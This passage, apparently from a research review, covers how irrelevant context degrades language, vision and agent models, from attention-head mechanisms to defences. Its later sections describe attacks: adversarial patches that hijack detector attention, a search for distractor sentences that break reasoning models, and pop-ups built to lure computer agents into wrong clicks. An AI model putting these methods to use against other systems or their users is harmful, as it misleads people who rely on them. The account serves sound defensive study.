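Irrelevant information therefore makes both people and models perform worse, but how the size of the effect compares is still unknown. The children and the models solved different problems, with different kinds of added information. Muth's students had to reject a plausible number, while the models in the flip experiment had to ignore thousands of nonsense words that contained no numbers. Gupta and colleagues leave a matched test of people on the problems they gave the models to future work. Until someone runs that test, it would be wrong to treat the 65% drop of 2024 as a failure unique to machines,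 or GPT-5.5's steady average as better than human.

Instability would be harder to compare between people and models than average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had each model answer every question 40 times, but a person would remember the question after the first time. A researcher could give the plain question to half of a large group and the padded one to the other half, then calculate the change in accuracy for each question. But if people are like models, and irrelevant text affects each of them on different questions, their gains and losses would largely cancel out within each question, so the group's accuracy could look stable even if many individuals' answers were not.

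## Tracing the interference inside language models

To find out why an irrelevant sentence changes a model's answer, researchers run the model once on the question alone (the clean run) and once with the sentence before the question. They then repeat the second run, but replace the output of one part of the model, such as a single attention head, with its output from the clean run. If the right answer recovers, that part was carrying some of the interference. Researchers call this method activation patching or causal tracing. Suppose "Berlin" leads the next-best answer by 3 points in the clean run and by 1 point when the irrelevant sentence is added. If swapping in one head's clean output raises the lead to 1.5, that head can account for a quarter of the loss.

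These shares can't simply be added together, because several parts may carry the same information. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) restored whole groups of parts in five models. On average, the effect was about a third of what adding up the separate swaps would give.

The method requires access to a model's internal values, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5.5. The results below come from open models, nearly all of them small.

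### An unrelated sentence before a question about Germany

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied five open language models with at most about 8 billion parameters, none of which had been further trained to act as an assistant. In the running example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is", and the researchers recorded how different prefixes changed the score of "Berlin".

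| Text before the question | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A model turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A drop of 1.1 in the score for "Berlin" therefore lowers its odds against a word with an unchanged score by a factor of about 3. After "Calculator", the odds fall by a factor of only 1.2. A lone "Calculator" is arguably odder before a question about Germany, so the harm does not seem to grow with oddness. However, comparing two prefixes of different lengths can't establish this.

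A drop in the right answer's score can also exaggerate the damage, because probabilities don't change if every word's score falls by the same amount. In Llama 3.1, short unrelated statements lowered the right answer's score by 1.45 on average but reduced its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. In Qwen2.5, they raised the right answer's score. Unrelated passages of about 100 tokens reduced the lead more, by 0.7 to 1.3 points in all five models.

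### From the prefix to the answer

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and units called MLPs. The MLPs add information associated with the word at each position, such as facts about Germany at "Germany". The model predicts the next word from the values built up at the last position, here the word "is".

Kukreja and colleagues found that the sentence about computers left the facts about Germany essentially intact. The MLPs also added associations to "Computers", as they would in any sentence.

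Some heads then copy words from the prefix to the last position. To confirm this, the researchers replaced what a head took from one prefix word with what it would have taken from another, while keeping the head's weights the same. The head's output shifted toward the new word.

Other heads, in the middle layers, pick out words that could answer the question. When the prompt stated the answer, these heads put 19% to 27% of their weight on it and about 1% on unrelated text. The model therefore filters out most irrelevant text at this stage, but its support for "Berlin" still falls.

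The researchers next restored the clean outputs of all the attention heads in the middle third of the layers. In four of the five models, this recovered 41% to 90% of the score that the right answer had lost because of useless text. But in those models it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit when the prefix stated the answer.

### Intrusion heads

To find a more specific cause, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head *h* an intrusion score:

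s(h) = average of a × max(0, c₀ − c₁)

Here a is the share of the head's attention weight that falls on the prefix when the model predicts the answer. The head's direct contribution to the right answer's score is c₀ without the prefix and c₁ with it. The average covers many questions and prefixes. If a head puts 30% of its weight on the prefix and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.8 to 0.3, it gets 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15 for that prompt. A head gets zero if it puts no weight on the prefix or if its contribution rises.

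The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. A high score shows only that attention to the prefix and lost support for the right answer occur together, so the researchers tested the top twenty heads by restoring their clean outputs. In Llama 3.1, this recovered 24% of the score that the right answer lost after short prefixes, compared with 2% for twenty random heads.

The right answer lost support because these heads contributed less from the rest of the prompt, not because they carried something from "Computers" that counted against "Berlin". The researchers measured the heads' contributions from the prefix and from the rest of the prompt separately. The prefix mostly raised the scores of its own words and had almost no direct effect on the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, the most extreme case, the support from twenty such heads fell by 2.95 points, and the prefix directly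 accounted for only 0.04 of that.

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so any weight on the prefix must come from elsewhere. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, almost all of it came from a marker at the start of the prompt rather than from the question. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 XL, the words that express the relation, such as "capital", lost about 9 percentage points. Lost weight on the question can therefore explain only part of the harm. In three models, the largest loss was in what the heads took from the last position, perhaps because earlier layers had already changed the values there.

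Kukreja and colleagues compared the irrelevant prefixes with neutral filler of exactly the same length, a control like the toaster for the hydrant. The heads still promoted the prefix's words, but much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared. This suggests that much of the lost support comes from adding text at all, whatever it is about.

### Repairs, and what they require

The researchers then blocked about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from drawing on the added text. They excluded heads that help the model find answers in useful text. A blocked head still draws on the other text, and its weights there increase to compensate. For example, a head that had put 20% of its weight on the added text now draws 1.25 times as much from the other text.

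They also tried replacing the model's entire internal state at the last position with the state from a clean run. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered.

| Test | Clean state restored | About ten heads blocked | Twenty heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with irrelevant quantities | 96.7% | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| Arithmetic with one irrelevant sentence | 108.8% | 58.5% | 27.8% |
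| Questions with irrelevant encyclopedia passages | 85.5% | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| Medical questions with irrelevant abstracts | 99.3% | 63.3% | 35.9% |
| Average | 97.6% | 56.9% | 30.5% |

Blocking twenty heads worked less well because the larger set included some that also attended to useful text. Llama 3.1 answered 68% of the encyclopedia questions correctly with only the relevant passages, 18% after the researchers added eight irrelevant ones, and 47% when they also blocked the ten heads. The 57% average recovery may be slightly high. In the conditions where the researchers tried all three repairs, recovery on the medical questions was 45%, which would lower the average to about 52%.

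The 97.6% figure is less informative than it looks because the researchers restored the clean state in Llama 3.1 with only two of the 32 layers left to run. By then the state contains most of the clean run's answer, so restoring it is close to copying in that answer. The method also requires running the model without the irrelevant text, which already produces the better answer.

Once someone has chosen the heads, blocking them doesn't require a clean run, but it does require knowing which part of the prompt to block them from. When a prompt contained both useful and irrelevant text, blocking a set of twenty heads from both made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. Someone who knew which passages were irrelevant could delete them instead of blocking heads.

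It is also unclear how well the Germany example explains the gains on longer tasks. The researchers chose the ten heads using questions of that kind, but blocking those heads in Llama 3.1 raised the right answer's score on such questions by only about 0.01. When they repeated the selection on the assistant version of the model, only six of the ten heads were the same.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, found a repair that needs no clean run or list of irrelevant passages. They measured how much removing each word of a prompt changed the probability of the model's response, then asked the model whether its response depended on that word. From the words the model classed as unimportant, they chose the most influential, blanked out its stored values and had the model answer again. This raised accuracy on arithmetic by up to 8.9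 points but took two to three times the usual computation.

### Words already in the prompt

Language models also tend to assign a higher probability to any word already in the prompt, such as "yellow" in the question about Greece. This is a separate effect, which Jingcheng Niu and colleagues named "contextual entrainment" in *Llama See, Llama Do*. The distracting words typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and including them in the prompt could make them 10 to 100 times more likely.

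False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". The two sentences differ by one word, so this is close to the missing comparison between an odd sentence and an ordinary one, although a false statement is not quite the same as an out-of-place one.

To find the heads responsible, Niu's team gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 an on–off switch. They trained the switches to favour the right answer over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this turned off 36 heads. With a distracting statement in the prompt, the distracting word ranked about 38th on average among possible next words. Turning off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th, close to its rank without the statement, and changed scores on other tasks little.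 Even with all the heads on, the right answer ranked first on average, so the statement had made the distracting word much more likely, but generally not more likely than the right answer.

Niu's team found different heads for different kinds of question and concluded that the heads were specific to each kind. Zheng and Shi (2026) revised that conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. A shared set of 80 heads, which they selected using 19 kinds of relation at once, worked slightly better on average than sets selected for each relation separately. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* tested more broadly, across 26 models, and found that whole sentences from the prompt also become more likely, and that the effect shrinks as models get larger.

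None of the top twenty intrusion heads in Llama 3.1 was among the 36 heads that Niu's team found for capital cities. Chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one head, so this is weak evidence that the two groups are unusually separate. But seventeen of the twenty intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with three of the 36. Promoting the wrong words and weakening the right answer therefore seem to be at least partly different processes.

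### When attention is spread thin

Adding text can also reduce a head's weight on the relevant word even when no single addition attracts much weight. A head scores every token and converts the scores into weights using the same formula that turns word scores into probabilities. If the relevant token has a score of s and each of N others has a score of 0, the relevant token's weight is

w = eˢ / (eˢ + N).

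If the relevant token's score s is 8, eˢ is about 2,981. The token then gets 2,981 / 3,081, or 97%, of the weight when there are 100 other tokens, but only 2,981 / 12,981, or 23%, when there are 10,000. Its score would have to rise to 12.6 to keep 97% of the weight with 10,000 others.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that standard attention can't avoid this dilution. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores can't exceed δ, no token among n can get more than e^δ / n of the weight, a limit that approaches zero as the text grows. The gap averaged about 5.7 or 5.8 in two Gemma models processing roughly 4,000 tokens of code, and a gap of 5.7 limits any one token to about 7% of the weight at that length. But the largest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, which is enough for a head to keep over 99% of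 its weight on one token among 10,000. Heads with large gaps can therefore avoid much of the dilution at ordinary lengths.

Researchers can also counteract dilution by multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), this raised one model's success at finding a single item in 128,000 tokens from 0% to 98%, but the model reached only 48% on a harder version with several keys. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the formula with one that can give irrelevant tokens exactly zero weight, so some designs can avoid dilution.

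A token that scores close to the relevant one reduces the relevant token's weight much more than a typical irrelevant token does. In the example with 100 other tokens, adding one that also scores 8 cuts the relevant token's weight from 97% to 49%. About 3,000 more tokens with a score of 0 would be needed to cause the same drop.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this by hiding a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in long texts. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a small Qwen model recalled the code at least 96% of the time. When statements in the same format replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But some of those statements gave the river a different code, so no reader could have known which one was right. Without such a contradiction, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher in the shorter texts where Liu could check.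 The better evidence is that the weight the model placed on the hidden statement predicted the loss far more accurately than length did. This is still a correlation, because Liu did not change the weights to test their effect.

Dilution does not explain the Germany example well either. Kukreja and colleagues found that the right answer's score stopped falling once the prefix reached about 50 tokens, but dilution should keep lowering the score as text is added.

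### The same methods with pictures

In *Back to the Question* (2026), Huynh, Cohen and colleagues asked three vision-language models about one image shown alongside up to five irrelevant ones. Five irrelevant images lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average, while five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2. About three-quarters of the drop was therefore due to what the images showed. Telling Qwen2.5-VL which image to use recovered only 18% of its drop in accuracy.

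The researchers then blocked connections inside Qwen2.5-VL. Blocking those from the irrelevant images to the words of the prompt in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47% of the errors that the images had caused and made 5% of the correct answers wrong. Blocking connections between the images corrected only 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong. Irrelevant visual information seems to reach the answer largely through the words of the prompt. An out-of-place hydrant could affect an answer about a mug by the same route, but the experiment used separate, ordinary pictures, and nobody has repeated it with one odd object in a scene.

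Interference does not always pass through the text. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models on pictures that conflicted with their expectations. Replacing the internal values at the last position changed 2% to 10% of the answers, and replacing those at the text positions changed at most 2%. Replacing the values at every position changed 60% to 84%. The 97.6% recovery that Kukreja and colleagues found in language models may differ from these results partly because they made their swap near the end of the network, after most of the relevant information had reached the last position.

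In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant captions to pictures. The captions made seven models wrong on 3% to 14% of the questions they had answered correctly from the picture alone. The only internal edit that reliably repaired an individual answer required values from a run of the same question without the caption.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues had more success reducing reports of absent objects that often appear in similar scenes, like the missing ball on the baseball field. Weakening selected parts of the models cut these errors by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. These errors come from expectations about an ordinary scene, so the same fix may not help when an anomaly causes the mistake.

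### Limited attention in models and in people

The limited-attention account of human distraction fits some of these findings. An attention head has a fixed amount of weight to distribute, so distracting text that draws a lot of it leaves less for the relevant word, much as a gun may leave a witness less attention for a face. The right answer also loses support mainly because less of the information favoring it gets through, not because the distraction increases support for another answer.

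In crowded pictures, models also make errors like those people make when they have to answer quickly. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) found such errors in visual search and counting, and attributed them to interference between the representations of different objects. People can avoid this interference by attending to objects one at a time. Crowding causes these errors even when nothing in the picture is out of place.

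Other findings fit the human account poorly. A witness who stares at a gun may never take in the face, whereas the model still has its facts about Germany after reading the sentence about computers. Each of a model's hundreds of attention heads also distributes its own weight, and in some models most of the weight the prefix gains comes from a marker that has nothing to do with the question. Finally, a shortage of attention does not explain why a word becomes more likely just because it is in the prompt. Niu and colleagues say that their term "entrainment" implies no connection to the human phenomena of the same name.

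## Deliberate attacks that use context, and defences

If a vision system's judgment of an object depends on the surroundings, an attacker can change that judgment without touching the object. For example, an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign could put something on a nearby wall instead of putting stickers on the sign, where anyone inspecting it would see them. The attacker would not have to reach the sign, and inspecting it would reveal nothing. One object might also hide several signs, cars and pedestrians at once. Similarly, someone who cannot change a user's question to a language model may still be able to change a document that the model reads along with it.

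If an elephant in a picture makes a detector miss a cup, then one part of a picture can affect the detector's result for another part. Experiments with ordinary out-of-place objects show that this can happen, but they don't show how much harm an attacker could do, because an attacker can design an object for the purpose instead of picking an existing one.

### Patches that do not touch their target

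An adversarial patch is a small pattern that a program has adjusted, a little at a time, to make a model err. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) made one for the detector YOLOv3 that covered about 4% to 8% of each picture and worked almost anywhere in it. When they added it to COCO photographs at random positions, the detector's average precision fell from 55.4 to 13.8.

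That drop probably overstates the effect on distant objects. The patch must sometimes have landed on an object, and many of the detector's proposed boxes clustered on the patch. False detections there lower average precision even if the detector still finds everything else. In a webcam test, however, a printed patch made YOLOv3 miss objects that the patch did not touch. The patch had less effect on objects farther away and had to be larger to hide them.

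Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, avoided both problems. They put a patch in the top-left corner, used only pictures in which it did not overlap the kind of object they were trying to hide, and ignored false detections at the patch. Average precision for the targeted objects fell from 76.0 to 55.4 with the detector YOLOv2. It fell by about 35 points for trains and aeroplanes, but only 5 for dining tables. Each of these patches was made for one picture, but a single patch per kind of object lowered precision about as much on pictures that the researchers had not used to make it.

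Saha and colleagues attribute the result to the detector's use of context. Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment with shirts and pullovers showed that this could mean two things. The patch might exploit co-occurrence, here the learned association between trains and tracks, or it might add features that interfere with those of the train. A patch need not look like any object, so its success does not show that it works by imitating one.

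In *New Threats against Object Detector with Non-local Block* (2020), Huang, Wang and colleagues tested whether such attacks depend on how far information can travel inside a detector. They compared Faster R-CNN with a version containing a non-local block, which updates the features at each spot in the picture using a weighted sum of the features at every spot, much as self-attention does. They made separate patches for the two versions and placed them some distance below the stop signs in frames from car videos.

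| | Without the block | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for stop signs, no patch | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Pictures in which the patch hid a detected sign | 7.6% | 52.7% |
| Pictures in which a second patch produced a boat elsewhere | 0% | 53.5% |

The block improved detection by two points but made the detector far easier to attack from a distance. Huang and colleagues moved the first patch around the image. With the block, the patch hid the sign more than 30% of the time from most positions. Without the block, it rarely worked unless it was very close to the sign. A printed patch also lowered the detection rate with the block from nearly 90% to just under half. None of the videos contained a boat, so the second patch made the detector report objects that were not there, in places the patch did not cover.

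### Attacks on attention

Transformer-based detectors rely on this kind of long-range exchange. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked four versions of DETR, a detector by Carion and colleagues that processes each cell of the picture using information from all the others. They tuned a patch for each of 100 photographs and put it near the top-left corner, where it covered less than 0.64% of the picture. Average precision, excluding boxes that lay mostly inside the patch, fell from between 53 and 57 to between 2 and 21, depending on the version.

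The patch works by attracting attention weight. In the earlier example of an attention head, a relevant token with a score of 8 got 97% of the weight among 100 others with a score of 0. If an attacker gives one more token a score of 12, that token gets 98% of the weight and the relevant one gets less than 2%. Lovisotto and colleagues tuned their patches to do this for as many cells as possible, so that cells all over the picture took information from the patch instead of the objects.

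Many later detectors use deformable attention, a sparse form in which each cell draws on only a few selected points. Alam and Alouani (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, found that the earlier attacks did not carry over to these models. They then succeeded with two patches, one of which redirected the model's attention to the other.

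Distance still matters for detectors that combine information mostly from neighbouring parts of an image. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports that an attack on YOLOv5 fell from a 95.5% success rate to 51.5% as the object that triggered it moved away from a stop sign. The effect was negligible beyond 30 centimetres.

Attackers may not need access to a model's internal values. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) used only the confidence scores that a detector returns with its bounding boxes. Their patches suppressed the kind of object the detector was most confident about in 77.5% of pictures with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with the transformer-based YOLOS. But the search favoured positions on or near objects, so these figures measure the detectors' general vulnerability, not how well a patch works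 at a distance from the object.

Vision-language models have a similar route for interference. Huynh and colleagues showed this with ordinary irrelevant images, and designed ones could do more harm.

### Random oddness and designed harm

Saha and colleagues also tried three unoptimised patches: a white square, random noise and an out-of-place object. Average precision was 76.0 with no patch, 76.3 with the white square and 75.9 with the object. This is one of the few direct tests of whether an out-of-place object affects the detection of other objects, and it found practically no effect. However, the object was in a corner and covered less than 6% of the picture, whereas Rosenfeld's elephant was often much closer to the other objects. Gains and losses can also cancel out in average precision.

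The optimised patch, with the same size and position, caused a 20-point drop. This shows that something in the corner can affect how a model judges a train in the middle, although the earlier result alone might have suggested otherwise.

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger contrast between random and designed changes of the same size, this time in newer transformer-based detectors. The researchers changed every pixel by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The experiment does not test spread, because the changes touched the objects as well as their surroundings.

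| Detector and change | No change | Random version | Optimised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, patch in the corner | 76.0 | 76.2 | 55.4 |
| DETR, faint noise everywhere | 42.1 | 39.9 | 1.0 |
| DINO, faint noise everywhere | 56.8 | 56.2 | 1.4 |

A simplified calculation shows why the gap is so wide. The patch in Saha's experiment contains 30,000 numbers, three colour values for each of 10,000 pixels. Suppose that changing each number moves the detector's score for "train" up or down by one unit. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically about the square root of 30,000, or 173 units. An attacker who knows how each number affects the score can make every change lower it, for a total of 30,000 units. Real detectors are not this simple, but many small effects can still add up if someone makes them all act in the same direction.

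The harm also depends on how well the attacker searches. Lovisotto and colleagues tested a transformer that classified whole pictures correctly 85.0% of the time. A patch covering 0.5% of the picture lowered this to 49.8% when a program found the patch by trial and error, and to 0.1% when the program used the model's internal values. Attackers without such access can sometimes build the attack on a different model. For example, noise that Jayasundara and colleagues designed for DETR lowered the score of a version of DINO from 49.2 to 12.2.

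Estimating everyday risk therefore requires testing ordinary objects in ordinary positions, while estimating security risk requires testing the best attack a realistic adversary could find. Using one estimate in place of the other can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### A sentence about cats

The best-known attack of this kind on language models added an irrelevant sentence to mathematics problems. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) had one language model add words to each problem and revise those words up to 20 times, until DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly. They used V3 because it was cheaper to test than DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model they wanted to attack.

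The search succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems that V3 had previously solved. Chance may explain many of these successes, because a model that makes a random mistake on 2% of its tries will make at least one mistake in 20 tries on a third of problems. R1 then got 114 of the 574 altered problems wrong, but people who checked these found that only about 60% kept their original meaning.

From the rest, the researchers picked three sentences that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They added these to 225 new problems. They then compared the error rates of R1, and of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, with the models' usual error rates.

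| Added sentence | R1's errors | Smaller model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 times as many | 1.94 times |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Suggested answer | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

Rajeev and colleagues say in their abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. These results do not support this claim, since the sentence had no effect on R1 and only a small effect on the other model.

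The threefold increase is also weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because it counts a problem as wrong if any of three tries fails. R1 normally got 1.5% of its answers wrong, and it got 4.5% of the problems wrong with at least one of the three sentences. If errors were random, three tries at the usual 1.5% rate would produce at least one error on 4.4% of the problems. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, and the researchers measured 8.0%. The separate figures for the advice and the suggested answer are better evidence of harm, though they are imprecise because there were so few errors.

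The suggested answer is also somewhat relevant to the problem. In one geometry problem, R1 gave the correct length, 61, without the suggestion. With the suggestion added, it ran into contradictions, referred to the suggested value of about 175, and gave that as its answer. A person unsure of their working might do the same. The example fits the earlier finding that added text is most harmful when it offers a competing answer.

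The sentences may also make models slower and more expensive to run. OpenAI's o1 gave responses more than 1.5 times as long in 26% of cases, and R1 did so in 28%. Rajeev and colleagues do not report how often two ordinary responses to the same problem differ by that much, so it is unclear how much of the added length the sentences caused. Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning became shorter, but they added thousands of words of padding instead of a single sentence.

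Newer models seem hard to disturb with simple additions. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes a test in which models had to continue reasoning that contained extra inserted steps. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 98% and 100% with and without the extra steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 96%. These scores are averages for one type of addition, and a targeted search might find additions that lower scores more. Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text affects different questions in different models, so an attacker would probably have to search separately for each model.

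### Checking whether the parts fit together

A defender can also use context, by comparing each detected object with the rest of the scene before trusting it. A boat in the middle of a road, for example, is suspicious. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes a system that checks whether neighbouring regions of the same object produce consistent results and whether the objects in a picture normally occur together, in those positions and at those sizes. The system generally worked better on pictures with more objects, because there was more context to check.

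This kind of check is better suited to attacks that make objects appear than to attacks that make them disappear. A street without a stop sign is ordinary, so if a patch hides the sign, the remaining objects still go together. Comparing neighbouring regions might help if parts of the hidden sign still produce a response.

The main drawback is false alarms on real but unusual scenes. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 pictures contain an attack and that the check catches 9 of them. If it also flags 2% of the other pictures because something in them is odd, it will raise about 200 false alarms, and only 4% of its warnings will be about attacks. A system that stops or ignores an object after each warning would mostly be reacting to things like sofas on sidewalks, which a driver needs to know about.

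Another defence is to look for the patch itself. Saha and colleagues trained a network that recognised 98% of the pictures containing their patches. They then made new patches to fool both this network and the detector. The network caught under 6% of the new patches, which harmed the detector almost as much as the earlier ones. Blurring the pictures raised average precision under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but patches that took the blurring into account lowered it to 53.3. A defence that works against existing patches may therefore fail once attackers know about it.

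### Limiting the influence of the surroundings

Saha and colleagues tried several ways of making YOLOv2 rely less on the area outside an object. The table shows average precision with and without the patch, using one patch for each kind of object. They had to make new patches for most of these versions, because a patch designed for the standard detector would be a weak test.

| Version of YOLOv2 | No patch | With patch |
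|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Smaller filters in the later layers | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Training penalty for outside influence | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Training on out-of-place objects | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Training on patches (30 search steps each) | 70.5 | 50.5 |

Smaller filters reduced the area that each part of the network could draw on, and the distant patch then had no effect. But the detector lost 17 points on ordinary pictures, with losses of more than 30 points on sofas and trains and only about 6 on cars and bottles. A large object may not fit inside a small fixed area, in which case the detector loses information about the object as well as its surroundings. The change also reduced the network's overall capacity, which probably accounts for part of the loss.

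The training penalty was a gentler defence that discouraged the detector from relying on anything outside the box around an object, whatever the box's size. It lowered scores on ordinary pictures by less than one point on average and prevented about 40% of the loss under attack. Scores on ordinary pictures fell further for some objects, by about 5 points each for potted plants and sheep and by 3 for bottles. Recognising small or partly hidden objects often depends on their surroundings, as it did with the blurry keyboard and its monitor.

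Whether a defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If average precision over a mixture of pictures is roughly the weighted average of the two scores, the penalty raises average precision once about 8% of pictures contain a patch, and the smaller filters do so only at about 84%. A system in which one missed pedestrian matters more than many missed sofas would need a different calculation.

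### Guarantees

Limiting the influence of each part of a picture can also make it possible to prove that a patch will not change a model's answer. Suppose a model divides a picture into 100 overlapping windows, classifies each using only its own pixels, and chooses the most common label. It labels 70 windows "mug", 20 "bowl" and the rest other things. A patch that can touch at most 20 windows can at worst switch 20 labels from "mug" to "bowl", so "mug" still wins by 50 to 40, whatever pattern the attacker prints. The guarantee holds whenever the original lead is more than twice the number of windows the patch can touch.

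This proof also covers patches that nobody has thought of yet, which a test against known attacks cannot do. But it covers only patches up to the assumed size, and it fails if several patches together touch too many windows. The model also loses useful evidence, because it cannot use a saucer in one window to help identify half a mug in the next. Larger windows would restore some of that context, but a patch could then touch more of them, so the guarantee would apply to fewer pictures.

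Cropping each object before naming it, as R-CNN does, is a simpler way to guarantee that a patch outside the crop can't change the name given to a bystander object. But if the system uses the whole picture to choose where to crop, a distant patch could still stop it from proposing a box around the mug.

### Training with distractors

Developers can also train a model on pictures or text with misleading context. Saha and colleagues pasted objects from one training photograph into another, so that their surroundings became a less reliable clue. The patch then lowered the detector's score by only 5 points instead of 21. This suggests that the original attack depended partly on what the detector had learned about context, although the training may also have taught it to disregard pasted material in general. The training also lowered the score on ordinary pictures by 11 points, so by the same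 rough calculation this defence improves the overall score only if at least about 73% of pictures contain a patch.

Training on adversarial patches themselves worked less well. The detector lost 6 points on ordinary pictures and was less accurate under attack than the standard version. Making the patches is slow because a program has to search for each one. A version with a longer search took almost six days to train and scored even lower.

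Training with distractors also helped the language models that Yang and colleagues tested. But it is hard to teach a model to ignore an irrelevant sentence about cats without also teaching it to ignore a sentence that changes the answer. Kukreja and colleagues had the same problem when they altered models' attention heads.

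## Agents, robots and driverless cars in cluttered settings

An *agent*, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, can encounter irrelevant material at every step, whereas a model that answers a single question encounters it only once. An agent booking a flight, for example, sees a new page after each click, and any page may contain an advertisement, a cookie notice or a chat window. If one of these causes a wrong click, it changes what the agent sees next and can alter every later step.

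Suppose that irrelevant material causes a harmful flip in 1% of steps. If the steps are independent and the agent never corrects a mistake, the chance of at least one harmful flip in *n* steps is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is about 10% for 10 steps and 63% for 100.

The steps of a task are rarely independent. An advertisement may stay on the screen for many steps, and irrelevant text tends to flip the answers to a few questions often and the rest hardly ever. If the same is true of an agent's steps, the flips will be concentrated in a few tasks. In an extreme case, one task in 100 contains something that causes a flip at every step, and the other 99 have no flips. The average is still 1% per step, but only 1% of tasks go wrong, instead of the 63% expected if the steps were independent.

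The risk may also grow during a task, because an agent's prompt usually includes its earlier steps and any irrelevant material from them. Lee and colleagues found that models became less certain as irrelevant material accumulated.

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. For example, an agent that opens an advertisement by accident can go back to the previous page. If an agent undoes nine out of ten harmful flips, the chance of at least one lasting error in 100 steps falls from 63% to about 10%.

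In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) tested phone agents and saw both assumptions fail. When a tap didn't register, the agents usually tapped again, which corrected the error. They also tapped again when a new layout had moved the button, sometimes hitting the same wrong spot dozens of times.

### Pop-ups and misleading pages

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on single steps. The researchers made 1,198 simulated screens, each with a goal for the agent and a harmless distraction that suggested doing something else. The distraction was a pop-up, a fake search result, an invented product or a conversation in a chat window. On average across these four kinds of screen, GPT-4o chose a correct action 74% of the time and followed the distraction 9% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 68% and 14%. Most of the remaining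 answers matched none of the available actions. The researchers did not report results for the same screens without distractions, so these figures do not show how many correct actions the distractions prevented.

Making screens easier to read can make a model more likely to be distracted, because the model has to understand a distraction before it can follow it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written list of the available actions, it almost stopped naming actions that did not exist, but it followed pop-ups 26% of the time instead of 7%.

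*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested agents on whole tasks, using pop-ups designed to attract clicks. Each pop-up showed a summary of the user's request and told the agent where to click. On average, agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 58% of 50 easy desktop tasks without pop-ups and 10% with them. GPT-4o completed 64% of 72 easy web tasks without them and 46% with them. Clicking a pop-up did nothing in these tests, so agents mainly wasted steps, and many desktop tasks ended only when the agent reached its 15-step limit. A real pop-up could also open another website or install malware.

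The pop-up's wording mattered more for some agents than for others. When a virus warning replaced the summary of the request, GPT-4o's click rate on the web tasks fell from 62% to 1%. GPT-4-Turbo, working from plain screenshots of a desktop, still clicked the pop-up 90% of the time. It may have treated the warning as a problem to fix before starting the task.

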